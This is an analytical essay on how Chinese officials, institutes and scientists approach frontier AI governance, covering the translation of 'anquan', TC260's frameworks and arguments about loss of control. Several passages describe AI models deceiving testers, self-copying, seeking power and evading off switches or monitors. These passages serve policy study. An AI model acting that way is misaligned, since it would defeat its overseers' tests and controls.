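# Chinese views on frontier AI governance and the role of scientists as coordinators

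## Terms, institutions and people

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, standards, tests and informal understandings by which governments and companies try to control the dangers of the most capable AI models. In China this work falls to several competing ministries, an internet regulator, state-backed laboratories and a few universities. Some of the country's best-known computer scientists warn that future systems could escape human control and wipe out humanity. Many officials see the same systems mainly as a source of economic growth with manageable risks. A small group of senior academics moves between government, companies and foreign counterparts. These scientists act as coordinators who convene meetings, carry ideas from one audience to another and draft texts, but have no power over any of the parties.

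*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the concern to Chinese technical experts in the late 2010s. The science ministry included it in a set of ethics norms in 2021, and it became a regular subject of public debate after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### Frontier AI, loss of control and existential risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. In misuse, the system follows the instructions of someone who intends harm, such as a person seeking help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk also includes disasters that most people would survive. An AI system could escape its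 operators' control without causing a catastrophe, and much of the debate is about how easily one leads to the other.

Even "existential risks", the strongest of these terms, has a Chinese equivalent in use. CnAISDA, the network that China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, presented its founding proposals in English and Chinese, and Singer and colleagues reprint both versions. The Chinese version uses *shengcunxing fengxian* (生存性风险), roughly "risks to survival". However, the English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose such risks, while the Chinese mentions only early warning.

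*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) notes that *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either "general-purpose AI", which describes today's chatbots, or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually implies something far more advanced. A Chinese forecast about one can easily be translated into English as a forecast about the other.

### Anquan: safety or security

The word *anquan* (安全) is the hardest term here to translate because it covers both safety (protection against accidents) and security (protection against attack or political threat). A Chinese author can leave open which is meant, but a translator into English usually has to choose.

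Speaking to the Politburo in 2018, party leader Xi Jinping called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. *Anquan* can mean "safe" or "secure". Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, give the phrase as "safe, reliable and controllable", and an English reader pictures a well-behaved machine that its operators can switch off. If *anquan* is translated as "secure", the danger becomes a hostile power that might cut off or penetrate the technology, and "controllable" starts to mean controllable by the Chinese state. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, writes "safe/secure" and judges from the context that party leaders had for years mainly meant national security and sovereign control.

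Context can narrow the choice. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a party meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years, resolved to establish a system for supervising AI *anquan*. The clause appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety and directly after cybersecurity. A separate section covers content produced by generative AI. Sheehan infers that the leadership had in mind large-scale threats to the public, akin to industrial disasters or epidemics. The placement supports his inference, but it does not show that the leadership meant loss of control. The official explainer listed risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, and only a later article in the *People's Daily* mentioned "frontier safety technology".

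In technical standards, the word *anquan* also covers censorship. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) describes standards that took effect in November 2025. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it every month and guard against 31 "main safety and security risks", with breaches of "core socialist values" first on the list. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024 helped write these standards. Colville concludes that the pledge, too, puts political security first. That goes further than the evidence, since a company can help write censorship rules and still mean what it promises about catastrophic risks. But he is right that a Chinese text on "AI safety" may have nothing to do with AI escaping human control.

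A single test suite often covers both political content and safety risks. Elmgren and Guest found that the safety and values category of FlagEval, an evaluation platform from a Beijing laboratory, includes some items that check whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" and others that check whether it produces material useful for cyberattacks. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) cites a July 2026 study that found political requirements increasingly embedded in the technical standards for generative AI.

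English names are little help in telling "safety" from "security", because the same Chinese word is translated as both. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state-run *China Daily*, uses "Cybersecurity" in the name of the committee TC260 but "Safety" in the title of its AI Safety Governance Framework. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper uses "security" throughout a passage that begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, where most writers today would use "safety".

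### The government bodies

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues broad strategies, which Qiao-Franco and van Beek liken to wish lists. Ministries have a good deal of freedom in how they turn these strategies into rules.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the most power. It led work on the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI between 2021 and 2023, and a company must pass its review before offering a generative model to the public. Elmgren and Guest expect that if China ever kept a model off the market on safety grounds, the CAC would do it. They also consider it an undesirable partner for foreign safety institutes because it is the country's main online censor.

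TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, supplies the technical detail. Many of its guidelines are not binding on their own, but they show developers what the regulator is likely to want. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has used the committee to maintain its influence while refraining from new binding laws. In March 2026 TC260 created a working group solely for AI safety, which had previously been covered by a group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the group's vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency team, an industry ministry think tank, a police research institute and a state evaluation centre for information security.

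The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the commercial side of AI. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has tested AI products since 2018 and manages the industry alliance that issued the December 2024 pledge. Companies take its tests largely because a good score helps them sell their products. In February 2026, CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the expanded benchmark, and AI Safety in China reported that it was unclear when the rest would follow.

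The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research and uses softer policy tools. In 2019 it set up an expert committee on AI governance, which in 2021 published the "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence". These norms are non-binding and come from a single ministry, and they include a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, has recently taken a larger role in AI governance. It supervises the National Data Administration, which oversees data and digital infrastructure. In 2025, Singer and colleagues thought the commission might be the department behind CnAISDA but could not confirm it.

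Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe the industry and science ministries as more lenient and the CAC as favouring tighter control. Public anger at some use of AI tends to strengthen the CAC, while fear of falling behind the United States helps the ministries.

### The research institutes and Concordia AI

Institutions just outside the ministries do much of the research and organise nearly all of the meetings. Tsinghua University in Beijing is the main one. Its Institute for AI International Governance does policy research and hosts a regular forum for Chinese and foreign experts. Many of the institute's staff also work for the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds a Track 2 dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington. Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, who often report back to their governments.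 The dialogue with Brookings reached its tenth round in 2024.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gets its funding from the city government and the science ministry. It trains large models and built FlagEval, a platform for evaluating them. Its yearly conference has included a forum on AI safety, with Western speakers, since 2023. The United States has put the academy on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which makes foreign cooperation harder.

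Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, exists mainly to support Chinese industry and produce technical advances. It has become one of the country's most productive centres of safety research, though safety is not its declared purpose. Its SALAD-Bench, for example, tests whether a language model will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons or manipulate its users. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's large network of research institutes, takes part in the debate mostly through its Institute of Automation and through scholars who sit on the science ministry's committee.

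Concordia AI is an independent group in Beijing. It organises meetings between Chinese and foreign specialists, has worked with CAICT to collect examples of good safety practice, and in July 2026 launched the second version of a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a scientific survey that began under British sponsorship. Foreign researchers rely heavily on the group's English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which is well informed but not impartial, because Concordia AI works to advance the cause it reports on.

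### How academics reach decision-makers

Technology executives often dominate the AI policy debate in the United States. Chinese executives are less eager and less able to do so, according to Sheehan, and academics make up most of the government's advisory bodies. The clearest case is the science ministry's committee, where officials sit with scholars from CAICT, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua. The ministry issues the text they agree on under its own authority.

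Other routes are less visible. A ministry may commission a research report (*keti*, 课题) from an institute or ask it to comment on a draft rule. Prominent people can also send leaders memos with recommendations in the hope of a *pishi* (批示), a leader's written comment that can prompt a ministry to act. Qiao-Franco and van Beek count both among the regular channels, alongside public consultations and private discussions.

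Two groups of scholars, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other around the China University of Political Science and Law, have also each written a full draft AI law. In spring 2026, both groups published new proposals that explicitly addressed extreme risks. The State Council had included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the law was then set aside because of economic concerns. Expert drafts on similar subjects have had very different outcomes, so it is unclear how much of these proposals will become law.

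The most exclusive channel is a briefing to the leadership. Gao Wen, a Peking University dean and laboratory director, led the Politburo's first collective study session on AI in 2018. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that a self-improving AI would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. The Politburo did not hold another study session on AI until April 2025.

The universities belong to the same system as the officials. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national ones. This makes it easier for a professor to reach a minister, but presumably it also limits what the professor can say in public once the party has settled its position. Access also does not guarantee results. Geopolitechs remarked in 2025 that scholars were debating AI governance intensely, but that much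 of what they said seemed to have limited effect on policy.

### Six people

- Andrew Yao (姚期智), winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, heads Tsinghua's College of AI; his channel is personal standing, which Xi confirmed in 2024 with a public letter of praise.
- Xue Lan (薛澜) leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council from outside and has chaired the science ministry's expert committee.
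- Zeng Yi (曾毅), a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on that committee and directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing; he has also briefed the UN Security Council.
- Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a former president of the search company Baidu, is a chair professor at Tsinghua and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state academy with an advisory role.
- Zhou Bowen (周伯文) directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and since March 2026 has chaired TC260's working group on AI safety, which gives him a direct part in drafting standards.
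- Fu Ying (傅莹), a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and brings to it the contacts of a career diplomat.

### Three positions and four questions

Yao, Zeng and some of their colleagues warn that AI could escape human control and that extinction is a real possibility. Standards bodies and many policy scholars consider the risks serious but governable with ordinary engineering and regulation. For example, AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could get out of control but gives the problem medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely in the near term. A third camp puts development first and suspects that calls to slow down serve China's rivals. It can cite a party maxim that uses the word *anquan*, "failure to develop is the greatest source of insecurity". Some people,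 especially Xue, fit more than one of these descriptions.

The disagreements concern four questions. How likely is loss of control, and how soon could it happen? Do open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify, increase the risk? Do the scientists shape Chinese policy, or does the state mainly use them to speak to foreigners? And who should set the rules: national governments, the United Nations, or a smaller group of countries that build the most advanced systems?

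## Scientists who warn of loss of control and extinction

Chinese scientists who fear loss of control and extinction give several separate arguments. One is based on machines that improve themselves and another on an analogy with how people treat ants, and either could be wrong without refuting the other. The scientists also disagree about how soon the danger will come and whether to respond with more safety research or with limits on development.

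### The 2021 paper on an intelligence explosion

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is one of the earliest detailed Chinese accounts of the danger that nobody could control AI. Its seven authors include Huang Tiejun of Peking University and Gao Wen, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018. The paper was part of a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project on making AI *anquan* and "independently controllable" (*zizhu kekong*, 自主可控), which usually means not dependent on foreign technology.

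By AGI, Liu and colleagues mean a single system that can handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a new system for each. They thought that closer study of animal and human brains over the following 20 years might make it possible to build one on brain-like hardware. Their argument about loss of control has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can design the starting point of a system that develops itself, but the system could then write its own rules for improvement, possibly far more efficient ones than theirs.
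2. Each improvement speeds up the next, until the system is far beyond human understanding (an "intelligence explosion").
3. People can control a weak AI. Once a system surpasses them in every ability and is conscious, they can no longer be sure that it will keep obeying.
4. Good behaviour in early tests does not settle the matter, because such a system can work out its own strategies.
5. Therefore, if an intelligence explosion happens, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic", and people must arrange in advance for one that they can control.

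The premises don't fully support the conclusion. If points 3 and 4 are true, nobody would know whether the system would obey. That is a good reason not to build it, but it doesn't make disaster inevitable.

The paper's use of "consciousness" is another weakness. The 2026 essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that the paper uses the word in two ways. In one passage, human-like consciousness is something researchers should develop in AGI so that it can "learn to learn", and in another, consciousness is what makes AGI dangerous. The argument would be stronger without the word, since a system that made plans and hid them would be just as hard to control whether or not it felt anything.

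The other risks in the paper are more ordinary. Doctors cannot fully trust a machine's diagnosis if they cannot find out which facts about the patient led to it. Software can also fail, as when a number too long for the hardware brought down a European rocket.

Liu and colleagues think an AI system's values are too complex to check in its code. They would attach explicit rules to each action the system can take and have a separate monitor interrupt it when it breaks them. They also want developers to choose a system's motives before it becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people in every field. They recognise that this could go wrong, since a system with the goal of making people smile might simply stimulate their facial muscles. They are less consistent about how to instil human values. They call evolutionary algorithms a feasible method, but then say that reproducing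 the way people acquired their values would be extremely difficult without simulating a whole brain. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* likens these passages to "a ramble of some related thoughts", which is harsh but fair. Liu and colleagues explain the risks more clearly than the remedies, and much of that explanation comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

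Sheehan also finds little new in the argument and considers the paper notable because of Gao's influence. Concordia AI (2024) reports that Gao again recommended interpretable models, control over values, technical standards and international cooperation at a session it hosted in July 2024 at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. At the same conference he described AGI as a distant possibility, so although he warns that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic, he does not seem to expect one soon.

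### Andrew Yao on proof and deception

In July 2025 Andrew Yao, who works on the theory of computation, told the business news service Yicai that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). Mathematicians can prove that a sorting procedure will put any list in order, and in how many steps, but nobody can give a comparable proof for a large neural network.

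A year earlier, at WAIC 2024, Yao had credited Alan Turing with the idea that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power. Sun (2024) reports in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* that Yao thinks AI's power to solve previously unsolvable problems also makes it more frightening.

In June 2025 Yao predicted that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, quotes the remark from the *South China Morning Post* in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which also includes his call for attention to "existential risks".

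Yao's remarks about proof and deception are more worrying when taken together. Without a proof, developers have to judge a model by its behaviour, and a model capable of deception could behave well whenever people were watching. So the more capable a model becomes, the less its developers can learn from a good test result. Regulators also approve medicines on the strength of trials, without a mathematical guarantee, but a drug cannot detect that it is being tested.

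The weakest part of this argument is the word "will". A model that can deceive people may have no reason to, and Yao's sentence does not include one.

### Zeng Yi and the ants

In July 2023, Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. MIRI quotes him as saying that the long-term risk exists because "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He thought that giving it such reasons might take decades.

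He has explained this by saying that a future superintelligence "may see humans as humans see ants today", as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). People are much more intelligent than other animals and often treat them badly, so intelligence does not necessarily bring kindness. A superintelligence would therefore protect people only if it had a particular reason to, and nobody has yet provided one. It could cause human extinction without hating humanity, much as builders destroy an anthill because it is in the way.

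Unlike the ants in the comparison, people are designing the more intelligent being and can try to train it to care about them, but Zeng does not think anyone knows how to do this reliably. In April 2026 he told a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders that there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough. The comparison alone does not show that the problem is insoluble, and his estimate of decades implies that he thinks it can be solved.

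At the Shanghai forum in 2024, Zeng proposed an unusual remedy, a "harmonious symbiosis" to which both people and AI would have to adapt. He worries about AI that evolves by itself and learns to use human limitations to reach its goals. A fixed list of prohibitions might not constrain such a system for long. In the slides for his talk *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he presents risk prevention as the "passive" approach and "optimizing symbiosis" as the active one.

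Symbiosis differs from alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims match people's, which normally involves changing only the machine. Zeng told one audience that the biggest obstacle to coexistence "lies in humans, not AI". Developers can test whether a model has crossed a red line, but there is no comparable test for symbiosis, so it is hard to say what would count as success.

### Zhang Ya-Qin and the 10% proposal

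According to Yicai, Zhang Ya-Qin told the China Development Forum in Beijing that the risk from AI was still manageable because most models were limited to the virtual world, where they produce errors and false information. He warned that the risk would rise quickly as robots, drones and brain-computer interfaces connect the same software to physical machines and living bodies, and as economic, financial and military systems adopt it. Zhang expected large-scale application in various fields within five years. He said scientists and companies must therefore "simultaneously develop and govern", and developers should spend 10% of their funds on studying risk.

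The argument does not depend on AI becoming superintelligent, but it also does not by itself show that AI could cause extinction, since good engineering and inspection may be enough to make a dangerous robot safe. Zhang's fear of extinction has a separate source. At the Shanghai forum he listed existential risk from AGI alongside misuse, loss of control and the problems of AI in robots. He has also compared technology to nuclear physics and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium and radium.

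Events have also blurred Zhang's line between the virtual and the physical, since software can turn off a power station without a robot body. In April 2026, Zhang and Yao joined other scientists in London for a dialogue on AI-driven attacks. Its joint statement warned that groups with little technical skill could acquire some state-level cyber capabilities within a year and use them against critical infrastructure. Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, reported the statement in *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

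Yicai reports Zhang's 10% figure as a share of developers' funds, while Concordia AI reports it as a share of research and development effort. Neither explains why it should be 10%. At the Shanghai forum, the legal scholar Ji Weidong supported one-third, the share that Yao and Xue Lan had endorsed the year before in a joint paper with foreign scientists. Zhou Bowen said at the same conference that only 1% of the world's resources went into alignment or safety. If that is roughly right and refers to the same spending, Zhang was asking for a tenfold increase and Ji for more than a thirtyfold increase.

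These figures are all hard to check. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reach 10% partly by relabelling work it was already doing.

### Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° law"

Zhou's answer to the shortage of safety work is the "AI-45° law", which says that each gain in an AI system's capability should come with an equal gain in safety. The name refers to a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. Zhou thinks safety is falling behind and developers should return to the line. He presented the idea to the full conference in July 2024, and the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News reported it in *以善治促善智* (2024) ("promoting good intelligence through good governance"). *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that he may have taken the graph from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, which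 had published a similar one shortly before.

The law is best understood as a call for balance, because capability and safety have no common unit and the slope of the line depends on how each axis is scaled. Until someone decides how much safety equals one unit of capability, no laboratory can tell whether it is above or below 45 degrees. Zhou's colleague Wang Yingchun explained the law more loosely as progress at a ratio of about 1:1.

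Zhou has proposed a research programme to go with it. A paper from his laboratory sorts safety techniques into three layers, loosely following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning:

- "Approximate alignment" covers basic methods such as training a model on examples of good answers.
- "Intervenable" methods let people correct and control the system more precisely.
- "Reflectable" methods have the model examine its own actions and improve its understanding of human values.

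The argument behind the programme is that more capable systems will need more of the methods in the upper layers, that researchers can develop these in time with enough support, and that laboratories should therefore raise safety work to the level of capability work.

The doubtful step is the claim that researchers can develop the methods in time. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that some items in the scheme are still research goals, including mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. Zhou has since said that developers should move from making AI safe to making safe AI, but the training of SafeWork-R1, his laboratory's main example, does not obviously differ from the usual process for large language models. Still, his laboratory has produced a lot of safety research, which shows that he has backed his argument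 with staff and money.

### Malicious use or autonomous machines

Most of the scientists mention both misuse and loss of control, but they differ in how much weight they give each. The 2021 paper and Zeng's analogy are about machines that act on their own. The 2026 London statement is mostly about people who use AI to attack others. At the Shanghai forum, Yang Yaodong of Peking University was most worried about AI that copies and improves itself.

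Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor who helped found AI research in China, distinguishes deliberate misuse (*lanyong*, 滥用) from accidents (*wuyong*, 误用). He wants laws and public pressure against misuse and rigorous testing against accidents. In a 2022 speech he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons but said deepfake fraud was already a serious problem. His view of weapons now looks mistaken, given what Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were warning about in London four years later.

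He said researchers had assumed that they would lose control of machines only when these approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He argues that data-driven systems are already unreliable and impossible to explain, and that the problem will get worse as machines improve, because greater intelligence requires giving a machine some freedom and initiative.

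But "control" has two meanings in these warnings. A neural network that makes baffling mistakes is out of control in the sense that nobody can predict it, yet its operator can still switch it off. Gao and Zeng fear a system that people could not switch off, and evidence that AI is unreliable today does not show that such a system is coming. Zhang Bo partly shares their fear. He has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a "subjective consciousness" and has said that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the subject.

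### How soon

The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues summarizes the history of the Chinese debate on when AGI would arrive. It cites Zhang Bo's view in 2018 that true AI was still very far off, and the mathematician Xu Zongben's view in 2020 that autonomous intelligence would take decades. Huang Tiejun argued as early as 2015 that nothing fundamental prevented people from building a machine equal to the human brain, and that a "superbrain" could work without rest, cooperate in any numbers and improve itself. He has since consistently predicted that AGI will arrive around 2045, and in 2024 he repeated that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do.

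By July 2025, Andrew Yao thought AGI was coming faster than expected. Zhang Bo considered true AI distant, but even before ChatGPT he called the failings of existing systems an immediate worry.

Safety research is urgent even if AGI is a long way off. If Huang is right about 2045, and Zeng is right that giving a superintelligence reasons to protect people could take decades, researchers have little or no time to spare. Being calmer about the timeline requires assuming that someone can solve the safety problem quickly once AGI is near, and the scientists who warn of extinction mostly reject that assumption.

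### Safety research or limits on development

In 2018 two computer scientists debated AGI in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. Zhou Zhihua wrote that mainstream researchers were not pursuing AGI and advised against working on it because of the dangers. The other scientist, Huang, replied a month later that humanity could not settle for weak AI and that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence.

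Huang has since taken several positions. In a 2015 article, he hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people and that humanity might merge with it, though he admitted that nobody knew whether to expect "angels or devils". In 2023 he and Zeng signed an American open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025 he told an interviewer that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, which means speeding up defences and leaving AI development alone.

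Supporting a short pause is consistent with believing that defence matters more in the long run. But the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang chairs, has produced little safety research, so his call for stronger defences has had little effect there.

Zhou Bowen's law also leaves open whether a developer whose safety falls below the line should slow capability research or do more on safety. Nearly all of Zhou's proposals are for more safety work. Zhang Ya-Qin wants a larger budget for risk research and clear red lines on the development and use of AI. The statements that he and Yao have signed with foreign scientists even propose shutting down systems that cross such red lines.

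AI Safety in China reports a stronger domestic proposal from a senior legal scholar, who wants the central government to have the power to pause the development or deployment of AI systems that pose existential risks. To use this power, officials would have to recognise a dangerous system in time, and Yao's argument gives reason to doubt the tests they would rely on.

### How widely the view is held

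Wasil and Durgin made one of the first attempts to collect Chinese statements on extreme risks. They searched in Chinese for AGI, used the results to find further terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and gave priority to officials and to academics likely to advise them. Durgin translated the statements that had no English version. They did the same for the United States and concluded that leading experts in both countries acknowledged the danger.

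Wasil and Durgin's method cannot show how common this view is. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to AI safety and security, and they say they did not set out to describe the debate about whether such risks are likely. A search for Chinese scientists who dismiss the risk of extinction could have produced a similar paper.

The Chinese material is also thin, with only seven quotations on safety and security. Three come from one set of TC260 requirements, and two of those concern illegal or politically forbidden content. The other four come from the 2021 paper, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, and Fang Binxing, a network security specialist who warned in 2020 of disaster if AI came to defend a "right to survive". Wasil and Durgin themselves attribute the concern about existential risk to an "influential minority" of scholars.

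By contrast, students at elite Chinese universities surveyed in the same period were more optimistic about AI's benefits than worried about its risks, and they ranked AI low as an existential risk. The result surprised some Western readers, whose picture of Chinese opinion came largely from news about safety institutes and alarmed professors. The survey helps correct that picture because it also includes people who are not worried.

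But the survey covered students at elite universities, who are not typical of the public and are not the scientists who advise the government. Their low ranking of AI shows only that they feared other things more, and someone could rank AI below nuclear war and still consider it very dangerous. Neither the survey nor Wasil and Durgin's collection measures what Chinese AI researchers think in 2026, after two years of major changes in the models.

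One can also fairly ask whether the scientists mean what they say, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* offers a sensible way to judge. Prominent people in China sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but they have more freedom on issues where the leadership has not settled its view. Some may talk about extinction to be counted among the world's far-sighted scientists. The warnings are much less likely to be a show for foreigners, since many come from speeches that were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad.

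More recently, people in or close to power have also spoken of loss of control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on WAIC 2025 reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned of loss of control through recursive self-improvement, the same mechanism as in the 2021 paper. In July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control". DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech describes this as his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the scientists' concern about alignment.

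Scholars outside computer science also discuss this risk. In *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Zhang 2024), Yao Xu and Zhang Ao of Fudan University treat extinction as a possible outcome, partly through changes in warfare and the climate. They add that AGI, on which the whole risk depends, still faces obstacles.

Other scholars doubt that there is much agreement. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), of Tsinghua, describes how scientists and policymakers "nodded gravely" at WAIC 2025 when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, warned that AI might threaten human survival. Dong calls this an apparent consensus that hides a deeper paradox. People can agree with Hinton's warning without putting extinction above the other risks of AI, let alone committing to slow its development.

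## The view that the risks are serious but governable

Most of the people who write China's AI standards or advise its ministries accept that loss of control could happen. They list it among many other risks, such as biased data, job losses and forbidden political content, and expect officials and companies to contain it, like the others, through classification, testing, monitoring and rules. A September 2026 Reuters report, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, describes Chinese policymakers as treating AI as "a powerful but governable technology". Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". His organisation exists partly to bring the two groups together, so he has a reason to stress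 agreement.

Some of the confidence comes from China's existing institutions. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, many Chinese experts think their country has built a fairly comprehensive system, with several agencies covering various sectors and layers of the industry, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. Their daily concerns are practical, such as filing models with the regulator, content rules and copyright.

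The position also assumes that harm always develops through stages such as data collection, training, release and use, so people can inspect each stage and fix problems before the damage spreads. Andrew Yao's warning about deception casts doubt on this, because a sufficiently capable system might pass every inspection. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people will detect problems while they can still correct them.

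### Framework 1.0 (2024)

TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, under the guidance of the CAC. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reprinted the English text as *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260 says the framework is meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing had announced the year before, and to build consensus among governments, companies, researchers and others.

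Geopolitechs counts three classes of risk in this version. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, for example when nobody can explain a model's output or when biased data leads it to discriminate. Application risks come from its use, as with deepfakes, faulty chips or failures in critical infrastructure. Derivative risks are indirect effects on society, such as unemployment and data centres' electricity use. Wen Yuheng (文禹衡), a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, instead dates the derivative class to version 2.0, according to the Korean news site OhmyNews in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling warning on AI risk"). The two accounts differ mostly in labels, since version 1.0 did briefly mention employment.

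The drafters wrote that they could not rule out a loss of control in which a future AI obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for power. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), another version of the Reuters report, calls this China's first explicit scenario of the kind. The drafters gave it no probability or date, so it commits them to very little. They also recognised that AI could lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, judged the treatment of frontier risks "substantial", which is fair compared with earlier Chinese standards documents.

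The countermeasures were mostly principles and general advice to developers, service providers and users. Geopolitechs likens version 1.0 to a "declaration". It had no legal force, but four months later, in January 2025, TC260 released a draft list of the technical standards needed to put it into practice. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that some of these standards took effect within the following nine months. The ones they mention cover the labelling of AI-generated content, a much easier subject than pathogens or self-copying software.

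### Framework 2.0 (2025)

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. China's national computer emergency team led the drafting, with research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei taking part. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the overall structure stayed the same, with sections on principles, risks, technical measures and safety guidelines. The new version lists nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. It also gives more than thirty instructions for the stages of a system's life, including that developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model and that operators should keep logs.

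TC260 also began to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what kind of task it performs and how widely people use it. A program that sorts photographs for a few hundred customers would presumably score low on all three, and an advanced agent that helps run a national power grid would score high. The drafters left the details to each sector's regulators. Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

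The drafters now described loss of control more specifically, as a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence after which an AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power. This is close to the intelligence explosion that Gao Wen and his co-authors described in 2021. The drafters added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", and put human control first in an appendix on trustworthy AI. People should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

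Two scholars close to the process considered these additions important. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote in an explainer that version 2.0 had made existential risks a policy consideration. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory saw a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. Wang wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the framework should protect humanity's long-term survival, along with national security and social stability.

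The off switch is a sensible precaution against an agent that malfunctions, but it is much less convincing against the system in TC260's own scenario. An AI that seeks power and copies itself would have reason to avoid the switch and might have copies running elsewhere. The drafters described the danger in nearly the same terms as the scientists who fear extinction, but proposed a safeguard suited to a less serious danger.

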